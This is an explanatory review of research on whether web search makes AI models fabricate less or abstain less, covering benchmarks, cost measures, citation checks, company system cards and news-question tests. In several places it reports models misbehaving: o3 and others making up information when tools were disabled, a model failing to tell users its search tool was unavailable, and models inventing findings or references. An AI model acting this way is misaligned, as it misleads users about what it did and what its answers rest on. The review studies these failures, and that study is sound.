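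Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable half contains:

- questions about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup
- questions with a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay
- questions that leave out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state

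The answerable half of the questions resembles the unanswerable half in length and subject, so a model can't easily tell them apart by style. On an unanswerable question, a model is right if it abstains, whether by saying that nobody knows, pointing out the false premise or asking what the user meant.

The team gave OpenAI's o4-mini caps from 0 to 19 searches per question. With no search, it answered 62.5% of the answerable questions correctly. Its accuracy jumped with the first search, peaked near seven searches and then levelled off at about 74%. It abstained on 52.3% of the unanswerable questions with no search, but on only 46.3% with a cap of 19.

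Over both halves combined, o4-mini was right 57.4% of the time with no search, 59.9% with a cap of one search and 60.9% with a cap of three. No higher cap did better. Results for caps above three differ by less than one point, which is too little to interpret, but the gain from the first search and the overall fall in abstention are clearer.

Xie and colleagues also compared nine models with no search and with up to ten searches per question:

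| Average of nine models | No search | Up to ten searches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstention on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |

The paper describes these changes as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss. Both figures are relative to the starting values, since 13.3 points is 24.0% of 55.5 and 7.0 points is 12.8% of 54.7. Anyone who reads them as percentage points will think search had almost twice the effect it did.

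Most of the loss in abstention comes from one small open model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. Search barely changed how often those eight abstained on questions about things nobody knows. The nine models' individual figures average 53.6% without search, not the 54.7% in the table, so the true loss is closer to six points than seven. Answer accuracy rose with search for all nine models.

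A model can also fail to abstain without making anything up. If it answers "Tbilisi" to the question about Georgia, it fails the test, although Tbilisi is the capital of the country. So the experiment shows that search makes models somewhat more likely to answer, and much more likely in one case, but it doesn't measure how often they made something up.

### The cost of a correct answer

To compare what models spend on searching with what they gain, Xie and colleagues use a measure called tokens per correctness, or TPC:

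TPC = total cost of all questions / number of correct responses

The cost of one question, measured in written tokens as before, is *g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*, where *g* is the number of tokens written, *x* the number of tokens read and *s* the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. A response is correct if it gives the right answer or abstains on an unanswerable question.

Suppose a model answers ten questions without searching, writes 100 tokens for each and gets five right. Ignoring the few tokens in the questions, its TPC is 1,000 / 5 = 200. If it searches once per question and reads 2,000 tokens of results each time, the count for each question is 100 + 500 + 500 = 1,100 tokens. With seven right, the TPC is 11,000 / 7, or about 1,571. If a second search adds another 1,000 tokens to the count for each question but produces no more correct answers, the TPC rises to 21,000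 / 7 = 3,000.

Search doubled the nine models' average TPC, from 382 to 765. The searches may still have been worthwhile, because TPC rises whenever cost grows faster than the number of correct responses, and one more correct answer may be worth a great deal. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that long searches can be justified in medical diagnosis or legal research.

They also measured wasted searches more directly. For each question a model got right, they cut its searches back one at a time to find the fewest that still gave a correct answer. Six models averaged 0.62 searches on these questions, when 0.36 would have been enough. But a model can't predict which search will be the last it needs, and this method treats a lucky guess without searching as proof that no search was needed.

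The TPC figures from different parts of the study are not comparable. For o4-mini, TPC was 7,490 with a cap of nine in the first experiment and 1,020 with a cap of ten in the comparison of nine models.

### What the search results say

Poor sources made the models search much more. When Xie and colleagues replaced a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with a collection of general web pages that excluded Wikipedia, the average TPC of six models rose to 3.6 times its previous level, but their abstention rate hardly changed. With live web search, the models answered correctly most often (72.3%) and abstained least often (46.5%), possibly because the open web covers almost every subject and includes pages that seem to answer unanswerable questions.

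Earlier questions in a conversation also affected how often GPT-4o-mini abstained. It was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question that came right after several answerable ones. After a series of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly.

Abstention varied most with whether the search results indicated that the question had no answer. The six models abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the relevant documents seemed to supply an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that there was none. But documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the search results, since people rarely publish pages about things that aren't known.

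This comparison groups questions by what the search returned, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. For example, a search for a famous unsolved problem is likely to return pages that call it unsolved, and a model is also likely to recognize the problem from training.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, avoided this difficulty by controlling the results. They took 557 questions and a searchable copy of Wikipedia, and removed every passage that could answer the questions. In one version, an ordinary search tool returned the best remaining matches, which were irrelevant. In another, the tool returned a short message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the information might not be in the collection. The models could search up to eight times and had no warning that such a message might appear.

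| Models | Abstained after irrelevant passages | Abstained after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 (average) | 24.4% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 (average) | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | under 1% |

For Haiku and the two Qwen models, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5% when the tool returned the message instead of the irrelevant passages. Both figures come from the same questions, so the message caused the change. But it had to replace the passages. When the tool returned them with a low-confidence warning above them, abstention rose by only about three points for Qwen3-8B and Haiku.

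Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the strongest models in the test, mostly answered from training. After the message, they were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on up to 43%, though the scoring program looked for exact wordings and missed some correct answers. Instructions in the system prompt worked better than the message for these two models, but raised their abstention rate only to 17.3%.

Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues trained with a reward only for correct answers, searched more in response to the message. Its average rose from 2.9 searches to 4.6 on one set of questions and from 3.5 to 5.2 on the other. Even with the extra searches, its reasoning in 72% of its wrong answers included a finding that no search had returned, which is fabrication in the strict sense.

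When the tool returned irrelevant passages, 65% of the models' wrong answers copied words from one of those passages. For example, if the alumni page with Hanne Brekke's degree did not exist, a search for her university might return a list of guest lecturers at Bergen. A model that then answered "Bergen" would have taken its wrong answer from a real page.

A real search engine can't easily send this message, because failed searches are hard to detect. Chandradevan and colleagues built a simple detector that uses the scores of search results to detect failures. When they set it to wrongly reject no more than about 5% of answerable questions, it caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other with Qwen3-8B.

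### Getting models to abstain without giving up search

Xie and colleagues tried several remedies that need no training. The averages for six models were:

| Remedy | Correct answers | Abstention | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| An instruction that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| A first step that judges whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
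| Extra documents saying that there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Without search, the same six models abstained on about 52% of the unanswerable questions, so one added instruction more than reversed the drop in abstentions caused by search. The instruction lowered correct answers by only 1.5 points. But the models still answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions under every remedy. The extra documents had little effect, perhaps because they ranked too low to reach the models.

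In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small open model for abstaining as well as for answering correctly, because rewarding only correct answers favours guessing. They found that a fixed reward for abstaining is hard to set. In training from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, compared with 1 for a correct answer, led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions.

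They therefore made the reward depend on how hard each question was for the model. If *p* is the share of attempts the model got right before this training, abstaining earns a base reward of 1 − *p*^γ. The exponent γ controls how strongly the training encourages attempts, and a value of 0.2 gave the best results. If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, abstaining earns about 0.45, far more than the expected reward of 0.05 for answering. If it gets the question right 30% of the time, abstaining earns about 0.21, less than the expected 0.30 for answering. A further adjustment changes the reward if the model abstains too often or too rarely during training.

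For a model that had already learned to search from examples, abstentions rose from 1.2% to 19.2% of questions, while correct answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. Wrong answers must therefore have fallen from about 44% to about 28%. Zhang and colleagues tested this on only one 7-billion-parameter model, but the result shows that a model can give far fewer wrong answers and keep most of the benefit of search.

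### Hard questions that take many searches

Searching in several steps has a well-established advantage over searching once. In 2022, Trivedi and colleagues reported that their search loop improved answers to multi-step questions by up to 15 points over a single retrieval. Today's tests require far longer chains of searches.

The best-known benchmark is BrowseComp, from 2025. According to *FALCA* (2026), it has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find, because the wording of the question doesn't lead straight to the right page. A model has to try many queries, combine facts from several pages and rule out candidates that meet only some of the conditions.

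An invented question in this style is "Which graduate of a Scottish university took over a tide-measuring agency from a graduate of a Dutch one?" Anyone given the answer, Hanne Brekke, could confirm it in two searches, but a model without the name might have to work through the heads of tidal agencies in a dozen countries.

Several later tests follow the same idea:

- BrowseComp-Plus uses 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, according to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026). The live web changes from day to day, so a fixed collection makes results easier to compare.
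- BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions in Chinese. Its designers started from a short answer and worked backwards to a question, as *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) explains.
- DeepSearchQA has 900 tasks in 17 fields, most of which ask for a complete list and not just one fact.

Running only a few searches does little good on such questions. *BrowseMaster* (2025) describes fewer than ten searches as often impractical. In *DeepDive* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model did better on BrowseComp-ZH as its limit on tool calls rose, but it needed a limit above 16 to beat another model of the same size that answered without tools.

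The clearest measurements come from Salesforce. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, gave GPT-5 the first 100 BrowseComp questions and varied both the maximum number of rounds and the number of tool calls in each round. A tool call was either a search or a request to read a page. When GPT-5 reached the maximum, it had to answer. With no tools, it got 8% right. With tools, its accuracy was:

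| Maximum rounds | One call per round | Three calls per round | Eight calls per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 48% | 56% |
| 25 | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| 50 | 60% | 66% | 65% |
| 100 | 66% | 68% | 63% |
| 150 | 70% | 73% | not tested |
| 300 | 67% | not tested | not tested |

With one call per round, raising the maximum number of rounds from 10 to 150 improved accuracy by 26 points. The researchers set the maximum and kept the questions the same, so this is good evidence that stopping too early causes wrong answers. Raising the maximum further to 300 made little difference, because GPT-5 usually stopped by itself after about 50 rounds. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

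The experiment doesn't show whether the wrong answers were fabrications. GPT-5 had to answer when it ran out of rounds, even if it had found nothing, so a low maximum forced it to guess. If it had been allowed to say it hadn't found the answer, the low maximum might have led to more abstentions and fewer wrong answers.

A higher search limit can help a model even if its longest searches are still the most likely to fail. *DeepDive* found that answers reached with fewer tool calls tended to be more accurate, but the model chose when to stop, so this is probably the same selection effect as in Kale's results.

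### More rounds or more queries at once

GPT-5 needed about a third as many rounds when it searched in parallel, with almost the same number of calls and accuracy. With three calls per round and a maximum of 25 rounds, it used about 16 rounds, or 48 calls, and got 68% right. With one call per round and a maximum of 100 rounds, it used about 46 rounds, or 46 calls, and got 66% right.

However, parallel calls can't fully replace rounds. Accuracy was 56% with eight calls in each of ten rounds (up to 80 calls), but 65% with five calls in each of about 16 rounds (also close to 80). The later rounds helped because the model could use what it had just read.

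When the maximum was 100 rounds, three calls per round also cut the cost of the 100 questions from $102.50 to $65.70 and the average time per question from about 25 minutes to 15. Lin and colleagues read some of the records to see why accuracy improved. In one case, the program that read web pages got nothing from a PDF about university fees and made up its contents. GPT-5 accepted this when it made one call at a time. When it made several calls at once, the made-up versions contradicted each other, so it searched again and found the right figure. Repeated reading can therefore expose a tool's fabrication, but a few chosen cases can't show how often this happens.

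*CHART* (2026) compared two copies of an open model, one trained to search once per turn and the other to run several searches at a time. Both had the same limit of about 25 searches. The parallel copy was more accurate on a test of 150 questions. The copy that searched once per turn processed 2.5 times as many input tokens because it reread its growing context at every turn.

Parallel searching does not help if each query depends on the result of the one before it, as in the question about Brekke's degree. *ParallelSearch* (2025) told Search-R1 to search in parallel on such questions. The model's accuracy stayed at 31% in one comparison and fell from 88% to 79% in another. BrowseComp questions usually contain many conditions that a model can check separately, which may explain why parallel calls work so well on them. *FineVerify* (2026) divided each BrowseComp-Plus question into about 13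 parts.

A model may also need training to use parallel helpers well. In *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a small model soon stopped improving when it got more turns. Adding helpers that searched in parallel improved its results at first, but the results got worse with ten helpers. After training to work with helpers, the model kept improving up to ten helpers.

### Current scores and the budgets behind them

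In February 2026, Lin and colleagues used parallel calls to get 62.2% from GPT-5 on the full BrowseComp test. In September, OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Scores for open-weight models, which anyone can download, vary more. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 91.2% for Kimi K3 and 44.4% for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

These scores depend on very large budgets. Anthropic let Claude Opus 5 use up to 10 million tokens per question. A team of ten copies of a pre-release version scored 93.6%, 3.1 points higher than the best single copy. The team also finished almost six times as fast as a single copy with the full budget, but at a higher cost. According to the ranking kept by Steel.dev, a company that provides web browsers for AI agents, a model with only 27 billion parameters scored 84.0% when allowed up to 1,500 turns.

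*DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, reports that training for this kind of work also takes many searches, often hundreds for a single attempt at one question. An ordinary chatbot answer uses two or three, so a BrowseComp score is a poor guide to what the same model does in a quick reply.

A larger budget can also raise a score for the wrong reason, because a model that searches long enough may come across the test's answers online. Anthropic checked its team runs for this and counted any flagged answer as wrong.

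A model can use extra computing to make repeated attempts as well as to search for longer. In *FineVerify*, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 53.3% of 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions with one attempt each. When it made four attempts at each question and a checking procedure picked the best answer, accuracy rose to 64.0%.

### Why more searching can help and still encourage false answers

Each round of searching can bring a model closer to an answer that takes several steps to reach. But when no answer exists, more rounds can only add pages, some of which will contain something that looks like an answer.

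In principle, more searching should help in both cases, because repeated failure is evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose a question has a 50% chance of having an answer online, and each search would find an existing answer 30% of the time. After *n* failed searches, the chance that an answer exists is:

0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 1)

This is 41% after one failed search and 14% after five. A model that reasoned this way would abstain more often after more failed searches, but o4-mini abstained less often when it was allowed more searches.

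The experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues suggests part of the reason. An ordinary search tool always returns something, so a model may not detect a failed search. When the tool reported the failure, some models treated the report as evidence and abstained. Search-R1 and the two strongest Claude models did not, so unclear results explain only part of the problem. Training that rewards only correct answers probably also contributes, at least for Search-R1.

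BrowseComp can't reveal this problem, because all its questions have answers. Abstaining never scores a point, and some test set-ups discourage it. The one in *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, prompts the model to answer before it runs out of turns. That makes sense when an answer always exists, but the same prompt in a chatbot would encourage guessing.

Whether a higher cap improves a chatbot overall therefore depends partly on how many of its users' questions have no answer. For o4-mini, raising the cap from 0 to 19 added about 11.3 points of accuracy on answerable questions and took away 6.0 points of abstention on the others. If *u* is the share of unanswerable questions, the higher cap gives more correct responses as long as:

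11.3 × (1 − *u*) > 6.0 × *u*

This holds until about 65% of the questions are unanswerable. If a false answer does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the limit falls to about 39%.

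## Test sets that count unsupported claims with search turned on

BrowseComp and most of the other tests described so far mark one short answer as right or wrong. An ordinary chatbot answer is longer and may contain ten or more factual claims, some well supported and others not. To measure how often a model with search goes beyond its sources, researchers split its answers into single claims and check each one. With search on, the share of faulty claims ranges from under 1% in one of OpenAI's tests to more than half in an academic test on scientific papers.

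### Three-turn conversations with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assault. A witness would testify that the mechanic said, the night before the crime, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether a court may hear this testimony. In every conversation, another AI model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after the first answer. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text.

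Half of the research questions draw on papers that other papers had cited only 5 to 30 times, so a model is unlikely to know their contents in detail. In law, research and medicine, an automated judge built on GPT-5-mini checks the answers:

1. It extracts single claims from the answer, each with the source cited for it.
2. It searches the web for evidence, up to five times, and stops when it has enough. The judge therefore uses iterative retrieval too.
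3. It downloads the full text of the most promising pages, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists as described, and whether that source supports the claim.

HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step, so the term covers unsupported claims that are not necessarily fabricated. In one case, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper it cited is real, but its authors chose questions whose answers should not change over time.

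To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of these three fields and checked five randomly chosen claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and field. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks the whole answer for software packages or functions that don't exist. One such mistake counts against the entire answer.

Two postgraduate students also checked more than 120 claims from ten answers by hand. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the automated judge matched their joint verdict on 87.9%. An older method that uses only search snippets matched it on 81.8%. All of these claims were about research papers, so the judge may be more or less accurate on claims about law and medicine.

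### Results with and without search

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search. The table gives the share of claims that failed the check, except for programming, where it gives the share of answers:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
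| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate of unsupported claims for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Because the researchers tested the same opening questions with search on and off, this is good evidence that search reduces unsupported claims. Search helped most in research and medicine. With search on, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on law, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

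The averages combine a rate per claim in three fields with a rate per answer in the fourth. With programming excluded, search lowered the average rate from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

The experiment compared two models with and without search. With search on, each model used its API's default settings and chose how much to search, so the results don't show whether a higher search cap would have lowered the rates further. Both models are about a year old, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Fan and colleagues tested Gemini only without search, because their judge could not open the links that Google's search service returned.

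### Invented references and real ones that lack the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong, either because no such source exists or because the model got its details wrong. Subtracting that share from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

| Model | Wrong or invented reference | Real reference, unsupported claim |
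|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed more than three quarters of the bad references for both models. This makes sense because a search result supplies a real title and address, so the model doesn't have to produce them from its parameters. But GPT-5.2 Thinking attached unsupported claims to real papers almost as often with search as without it.

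This probably happened because the models found the papers but did not read them. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and Fan and colleagues report that the models could not open these from the search results. A model that has only a title and perhaps a summary may fill in the methods and numbers from its training. Another search would probably return the same PDF, which the model still could not open. To avoid an unsupported claim, the model would have to read the document or leave out the detail.

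Part of the gap between the two models may come from the kinds of sources they cited. Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers, whose details are harder to get right.

Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers. The share of unsupported claims also rose from turn to turn in the fields that required citations. A model can copy an invented reference from its first answer without searching for it again.

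In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that training data contains a few traces of an obscure item, which gives a guess some chance of being right. The press release about Hanne Brekke might lead a model to guess in a similar way, since it confirms that she exists and supplies everything except her degree.

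### An earlier test on medical answers

Researchers had found the same weakness in medical answers a year earlier. In *SourceCheckup* (2025), Wu and colleagues tested whether the sources chatbots cited supported their medical statements. Suzgun and colleagues cite this work for the estimate that 30% to 50% of statements may lack adequate support. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer even when the model could retrieve pages. The models tested in *SourceCheckup* are from the generation of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, so its figures are now mostly of historical interest.

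The same article adds a test of whether a source is good enough for the user's purpose, which neither study checks. For example, a real paper may support a claim about a drug but report on a small trial in adults when the user is asking about a child.

### OpenAI's tests of false claims

AI companies report their models' error rates in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports false claims on two public sets of open-ended prompts. The prompts in LongFact are requests for detailed answers about concepts or about particular people, places and other objects, and those in FActScore are requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, then used a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure.

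The rates come from two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Prompts | GPT-5 Thinking, browsing off | GPT-5 Thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

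Browsing removed about three quarters of both models' errors in biographies, but only 24% to 43% of their errors on LongFact. Biographies are full of dates, jobs and places, which a model may not be able to recall from training but can easily look up. On the LongFact prompts, the models could already supply most of the necessary facts without browsing.

OpenAI also measured errors with browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the faster GPT-5 model that answered most questions, 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. These figures aren't limited to answers written after a search, because a model with browsing on can answer without searching. In the donated chat histories, ChatGPT searched for only 6.1% of messages.

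In another test in the same card, OpenAI gave models tasks that required tools such as a web browser, then disabled the tools or made them return errors. o3 answered deceptively in 61% of cases, for example by making up the missing information, and GPT-5 Thinking did so in 11%. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 Thinking during training for admitting that it could not complete a task. The drop fits the view that models guess partly because training rewards guessing, although the two models differ in many other ways.

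### What the companies reported in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 system cards don't continue the GPT-5 series of measurements. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI tested its models on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error.

OpenAI's August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), added prompts from fact-heavy conversations and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A new version of GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. This is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. OpenAI warns that it chose difficult prompts, so the rates don't reflect everyday use.

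In September, OpenAI repeated the test on flagged conversations for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models tasks that would normally need a search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. Users who aren't told that the search failed may assume that the answer is based on current pages.

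At the Astra launch, OpenAI listed an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. The benchmark appears to count misleading claims a model makes about its own abilities, such as saying it can do something it can't. It does not measure the rate of factual errors in searched answers.

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview can't be compared with OpenAI's because the tests don't count the claims in a long answer. According to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model answered 12.1% of the questions in a multilingual factual test wrongly and replied "unsure" to 55.2%. If every other answer was correct, the model was wrong on 27% of the questions it tried to answer. In another test, it rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

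Google's public benchmark of factual accuracy includes web search through the Brave search engine. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's own model leads the ranking. However, Google accepts models from other companies and keeps some of the questions private, which makes it harder to train a model for the test.

### News questions in six languages

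The BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues measures wrong answers, not unsupported claims, but it best shows where searching chatbots go wrong. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected the day's articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each language, all about specific details such as a number, a quotation or a place. Six models then answered them with web search on.

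Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions, and Suzgun and colleagues advise against giving much weight to small differences among the top models.

With search turned off, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%, still far above the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The events were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the options must have contained strong clues to the answers.

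Three AI models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. In the largest group, at 38.8%, the chatbot retrieved nothing useful, often when the question was about a local event. In another 32.7%, it found a source on the right subject that gave a different detail. It misread a correct source in 3.3% and overrode the retrieved evidence with its own beliefs in 8.2%.

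One Hindi question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who come from India. The BBC's article put it at 7%, but English-language sources give 10% to 12%, and the models answered from those sources. Their answers were wrong but not fabricated, like the outdated claim about Paul Strand.

This pattern helps explain why every model did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy in Hindi was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Some of the gap arose because the Hindi service covered more local news, but accuracy was also lower in Hindi on questions about the same subject.

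A further search in the right language might have corrected some of these errors. *CocoonBench* (2026) tests questions whose evidence is spread over pages in several languages. Of the errors that could be classified, only 5.8% came from models that stayed in the language of the question or fell back on English. In 37.8%, the model searched in some of the languages it needed but stopped before covering them all. This is direct evidence that models stopped searching too early, though the questions were designed to require several languages.

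Suzgun and colleagues also put a false detail, such as the wrong person or date, into some questions and added the option "insufficient information to answer". According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Grok 4 scored 70% on these questions and GPT-5 scored 19%, close to the 17% or so expected from random guessing among six options. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time, so access to search did not reliably lead the models to check the question itself.

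Citations were not a useful sign of accuracy either. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of the six models, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and ranked third.

### Why the rates differ so much

Both OpenAI's tests and HalluHard included GPT-5 Thinking without search. OpenAI found false claims at rates of 1.1% to 3.7%. In HalluHard, 46.9% of the model's claims on law failed, as did 83.8% of those on medicine and 87.3% of those on research. The model is the same, so almost all of the difference must come from how the researchers tested it.

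Much of the difference comes from the questions. OpenAI's prompts are about notable people and well-documented subjects, while HalluHard's are about details of court cases, medical guidelines and little-known papers, in conversations where early mistakes can reappear in later answers. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5 Thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA with search, because a short question with one clear answer is easy once a model can look it up. The results also depend on a model's settings. GPT-5.2's rate on HalluHard's legal questions ranged from 25.7% to 46.4% depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed.

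The tests also differ in what they count. OpenAI counts false claims, while HalluHard counts claims that the cited source doesn't support. Some tests report the share of claims that fail, and others report the share of answers that contain at least one failed claim.

Suppose a chatbot writes an answer about Hanne Brekke that makes ten claims and links each to a page. Seven are true, and their pages support them. Two more are true, but the linked pages don't contain them: her Aberdeen degree, which the chatbot links to the press release, and the year the National Tidal Survey was founded. The tenth, that she won a national science prize in 2019, is an invention. Three reasonable measures give three different results:

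| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are false | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Claims that the cited source does not support | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 1 of 1 | 100% |

A fourth measure, OpenAI's rate per answer in the GPT-5 card, could give 0%. OpenAI counted only major errors, and a judge might consider the error about the prize minor.

Rates per answer also depend on length. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one false claim is:

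1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 3% per claim, the chance of at least one error is 26% for an answer with ten claims and 60% for one with thirty. On ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer and got 4.5% of them wrong, so the formula predicts an error in about 29% of its answers. OpenAI reports major errors in 4.8% of them, so most of the model's errors must have been minor or clustered in the same answers.

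The last source of variation is the judge. OpenAI had people check the judge it used for the ChatGPT conversations, and they agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI looked into the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But OpenAI built both the judge and the models, so an outside check would be more convincing.

An imperfect judge distorts low rates more than high ones. Let *r* be the true share of false claims, *m* the share of false claims that the judge misses, and *f* the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then:

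*r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*

If the judge misses 10% of false claims (*m*) and flags 3% of correct ones (*f*), it would report a true rate of 30% as 29.1%, but a true rate of 1% as 3.9%. A rate as low as GPT-5 Thinking's reported 0.7% is possible only if the judge hardly ever flags a correct claim. A judge that lenient may also miss many false claims. If it missed half of them, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%, which is still far below any rate in HalluHard.

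## Audits of the AI answers the public sees

Auditors type questions into Google or ChatGPT as any user would, save the answers and check them against the pages they link to. This tests the finished product, whereas test sets measure models under conditions that researchers choose, often through an API.

Auditors see an answer and its links but not the searches behind it. They can measure how often linked pages fail to support the answer's claims, but they can't tell whether a given failure happened because the system searched too little or because it read the right page and left out the link.

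Two early audits are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since replaced most of the models. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found high rates of unsupported statements. In March 2025 the Tow Center asked eight AI search engines to identify news articles from short excerpts, and most answers were wrong. The newer audits below cover quick answers, not the long reports of deep research modes.

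### What Google says about AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. A version of Gemini writes them using Google's search system, and Google decides for each query whether to show one. More than 2 billion people see them, including many who never chose to ask an AI model anything.

Google presents its AI Overviews as more reliable than a chatbot. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), they show only information that high-quality web results support, so they generally don't "hallucinate" as other products built on language models might. An earlier Google post, *AI Overviews*, makes the same argument and attributes most mistakes to other causes, such as misread queries. Google is more cautious on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, which warns that overviews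 "can and will make mistakes".

If Google's description were exact, auditors would find almost no claims that lack support on the web.

### 98,020 claims from Google's overviews

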